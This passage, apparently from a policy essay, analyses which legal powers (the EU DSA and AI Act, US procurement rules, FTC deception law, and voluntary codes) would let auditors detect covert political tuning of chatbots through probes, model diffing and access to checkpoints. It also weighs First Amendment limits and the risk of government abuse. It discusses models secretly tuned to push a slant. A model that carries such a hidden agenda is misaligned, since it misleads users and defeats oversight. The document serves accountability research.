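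If that argument succeeds, the DSA would cover a political slant more easily than the AI Act would. The DSA requires designated services to assess negative effects on electoral processes, and regulators need not show that the risk comes from an advanced capability.

Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and researchers different kinds of access. Under the legal text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, designated services must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms when the Commission or the responsible national regulator asks. Regulators could ask OpenAI how it tests for political bias and which instructions affect its choice of sources. A company can shape an explanation more easily than a set of weights, so regulators would still need some way to check the answers.

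*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data. They can apply directly to the company for data that is already publicly accessible, or ask a national regulator to vet them and then request data that the company holds. The data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for vetted requests.

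Under Article 40, a vetted researcher might obtain records of which newspapers ChatGPT cited in answers about tax, and could use them to look for a slant in the search index. But the article does not mention activations or weights, and a company would probably argue that weights are not data in the intended sense.

Researchers also have to specify the data they want before they know what the company holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff". This would seriously hinder a search for covert tuning, because an outsider would have to guess the name or nature of a dataset the company was hiding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also identifies legal, technical and organisational barriers to using Article 40.

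The DSA can also apply to a chatbot built into a designated platform, even if the chatbot has no designation of its own. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation that covered Grok's use on X, though that case arose from sexualised images rather than political slant.

### American procurement rules

The American rule closest to a ban on covert ideological tuning applies only to models the federal government buys. President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

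This standard is close to the definition of covert ideological tuning because it depends on intention and disclosure. A vendor can meet the disclosure requirement by providing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results or similar documents. The order directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to avoid requiring vendors to disclose specific model weights "where practicable", so weights are largely but not absolutely exempt.

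In guidance issued on 11 December 2025, the budget office told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that need more detail can ask about training, bias tests, system-level instructions and changes made by other companies. The office advised against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

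An agency could compare the system prompt it receives with the chatbot's behaviour, and it could ask matched questions through the service it has bought. But it could not run a probe or compare checkpoints without the vendor's agreement. If a vendor breaks the neutrality terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The vendor could still sell the same model to the public.

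### The Federal Trade Commission and deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a consumer chatbot under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is generally deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If the tax chatbot's owner had advertised it as politically neutral, the secret tuning could make that advertisement deceptive. If the owner had said nothing about politics, the FTC would need to show that the silence was misleading, which is harder.

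The FTC used its investigative powers on AI companies in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Neither report describes an investigation of political slant, but evidence of these kinds could establish intent.

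The FTC can legally demand electronic files, so it could request training data, reward instructions or a saved checkpoint. A company could challenge the demand as irrelevant or too burdensome, and a court would decide. The agency would need technical staff or outside experts to run model diffing on any checkpoint it received.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment makes it hard for any American agency to regulate the political slant of a chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". If a chatbot's answers have the same protection, its owner is as free as a newspaper to use it to argue against a tax plan.

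Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if individual answers are not speech, a company's deliberate choice of a political line for its chatbot looks much more like an editorial decision. Evidence that a slant was intentional could therefore strengthen the company's constitutional defence.

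A disclosure rule would be easier to defend than a ban on political slant. American courts often let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A company ordered to reveal that it had fine-tuned its chatbot on 2,000 answers about tax would be disclosing a fact. An order to publish the chatbot's "political bias" would be more likely to fail because it would require a contested judgement.

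Deception is the safest legal basis for an American audit. Companies have much less constitutional protection when they mislead their customers, and the agency can compare the chatbot with the company's own promises without having to decide what political balance is.

The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, since it can choose which products to buy. But the Supreme Court has limited its power to use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded work. A vendor that sells the same model to everyone could argue that a neutrality condition also affects its public chatbot.

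### When government might impose its own line

Critics worry that officials with the power to audit a model's ideology would use that power to impose one. The closest example is China, whose 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Guidance issued in 2024 on applying the rules calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions to test whether their models generate acceptable content. An audit of this kind checks that a model has the political tuning the government requires.

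Officials in the United States have also used consumer law against political answers they disliked. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might be deceptive and demanded internal records about how the companies shaped them. An auditor looking for covert tuning would want similar records, but Bailey based his demand on a handful of opinions about a president from his own party.

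An investigation can pressure a company even if it never leads to a penalty. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, and found that the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting about X. An AI company facing similar demands might adjust its chatbot just to make them stop.

The wording of a neutrality rule can also favour one political side. The "woke AI" order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and offers no right-wing example. A vendor that wanted to keep its contracts might reasonably watch more closely for left-leaning answers than for right-leaning ones.

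Supporters of public audits make the strong counterargument that leaving companies alone keeps political control over chatbots with owners whom nobody elected and whose decisions users cannot see. Voters can remove a government and courts can overturn its decisions, but people who use the tax chatbot cannot object to a slant they don't know about. The executive order's defenders can also argue that taxpayers should not have to pay for a product with a hidden political purpose.

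Both dangers are real, and they depend heavily on how the power is designed. Officials have less room for abuse if they ask whether a company secretly changed its model, and whether it told the truth about the change, than if they ask whether the model's politics are acceptable. An auditor independent of ministers could test every large chatbot with the same published method, which would make it harder to single out one company. The European rule on switching off logs stops a company from learning the test questions, but it could also prevent the company from showing that evaluators had asked only about one party. The rule therefore needs a safeguard. A sealed record, opened to a court if the company appeals, would protect both interests.

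### What researchers can do without legal powers

Researchers can inspect an open-weight model without a regulator's help, using any test that is possible with the weights and permitted by the licence. A few projects, such as OLMo, also publish training data and intermediate checkpoints.

Published weights can be out of date. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already running on X, so finding no political slant in Grok 2.5 would not have shown that Grok 4 had none.

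Companies mostly offer black-box access to their closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give selected researchers free use of their APIs, which helps with the cost of asking thousands of questions. Companies can suspend the accounts of people who probe models in ways their terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, called on companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

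The EU code contains the most useful voluntary commitment. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams access to activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", together with the system prompt and relevant training data. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, and the company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

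These commitments apply to systemic risks, so a signatory could refuse to let evaluators search for an ordinary partisan slant. The company also chooses the evaluators, and it does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if it cannot find qualified ones. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments.

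### Which tests each power permits

| Power or arrangement | Tests it would permit | Earlier checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Checking design documents against the model's behaviour | Not named | Documentation, and more if needed to assess compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Probes, features, steering, comparison with open models, checks on the serving system | Not named, but arguably within reach | Not named |
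| DSA, Article 40 | Analysis of sources and other company data; regulators can also demand explanations | Not named | Uncertain |
| US procurement rules | Matched questions, review of system prompts and bias tests | No | Descriptions only |
| FTC investigation | Searches of training records and messages, model diffing on any files obtained | Possible, if they still exist | Possible |
| EU code of practice | Probes and other activation tests by approved evaluators | Not promised | Relevant data, as appropriate |
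| Open-weight release | All tests on the published weights | Only if published | Only if published |

The most informative comparisons require the checkpoint from before the suspected tuning, but none of these powers guarantees that an auditor will get it. The Commission could argue that an earlier checkpoint is a version of the same model, or that employee-level access includes it. The code slightly supports this reading, since it recognises that one model can have many versions. A company could answer that Article 92 covers the released model, not every copy saved during development.

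Regulators can obtain training data somewhat more easily. The AI Act explicitly gives national authorities access to the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include systems intended to influence how people vote. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, and a company with a secret political aim would be unlikely to declare that purpose for its chatbot. For an ordinary chatbot, the Commission would have to show that it needed the data to assess compliance.

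A legal demand for a model's files is useless if the company has already deleted them. Signatories to the EU code must keep certain documents, including descriptions of a model's architecture and evaluations, for at least ten years after its release, but the list does not include checkpoints or training data. A duty to keep the weights from before and after each round of fine-tuning would solve much of this problem. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.
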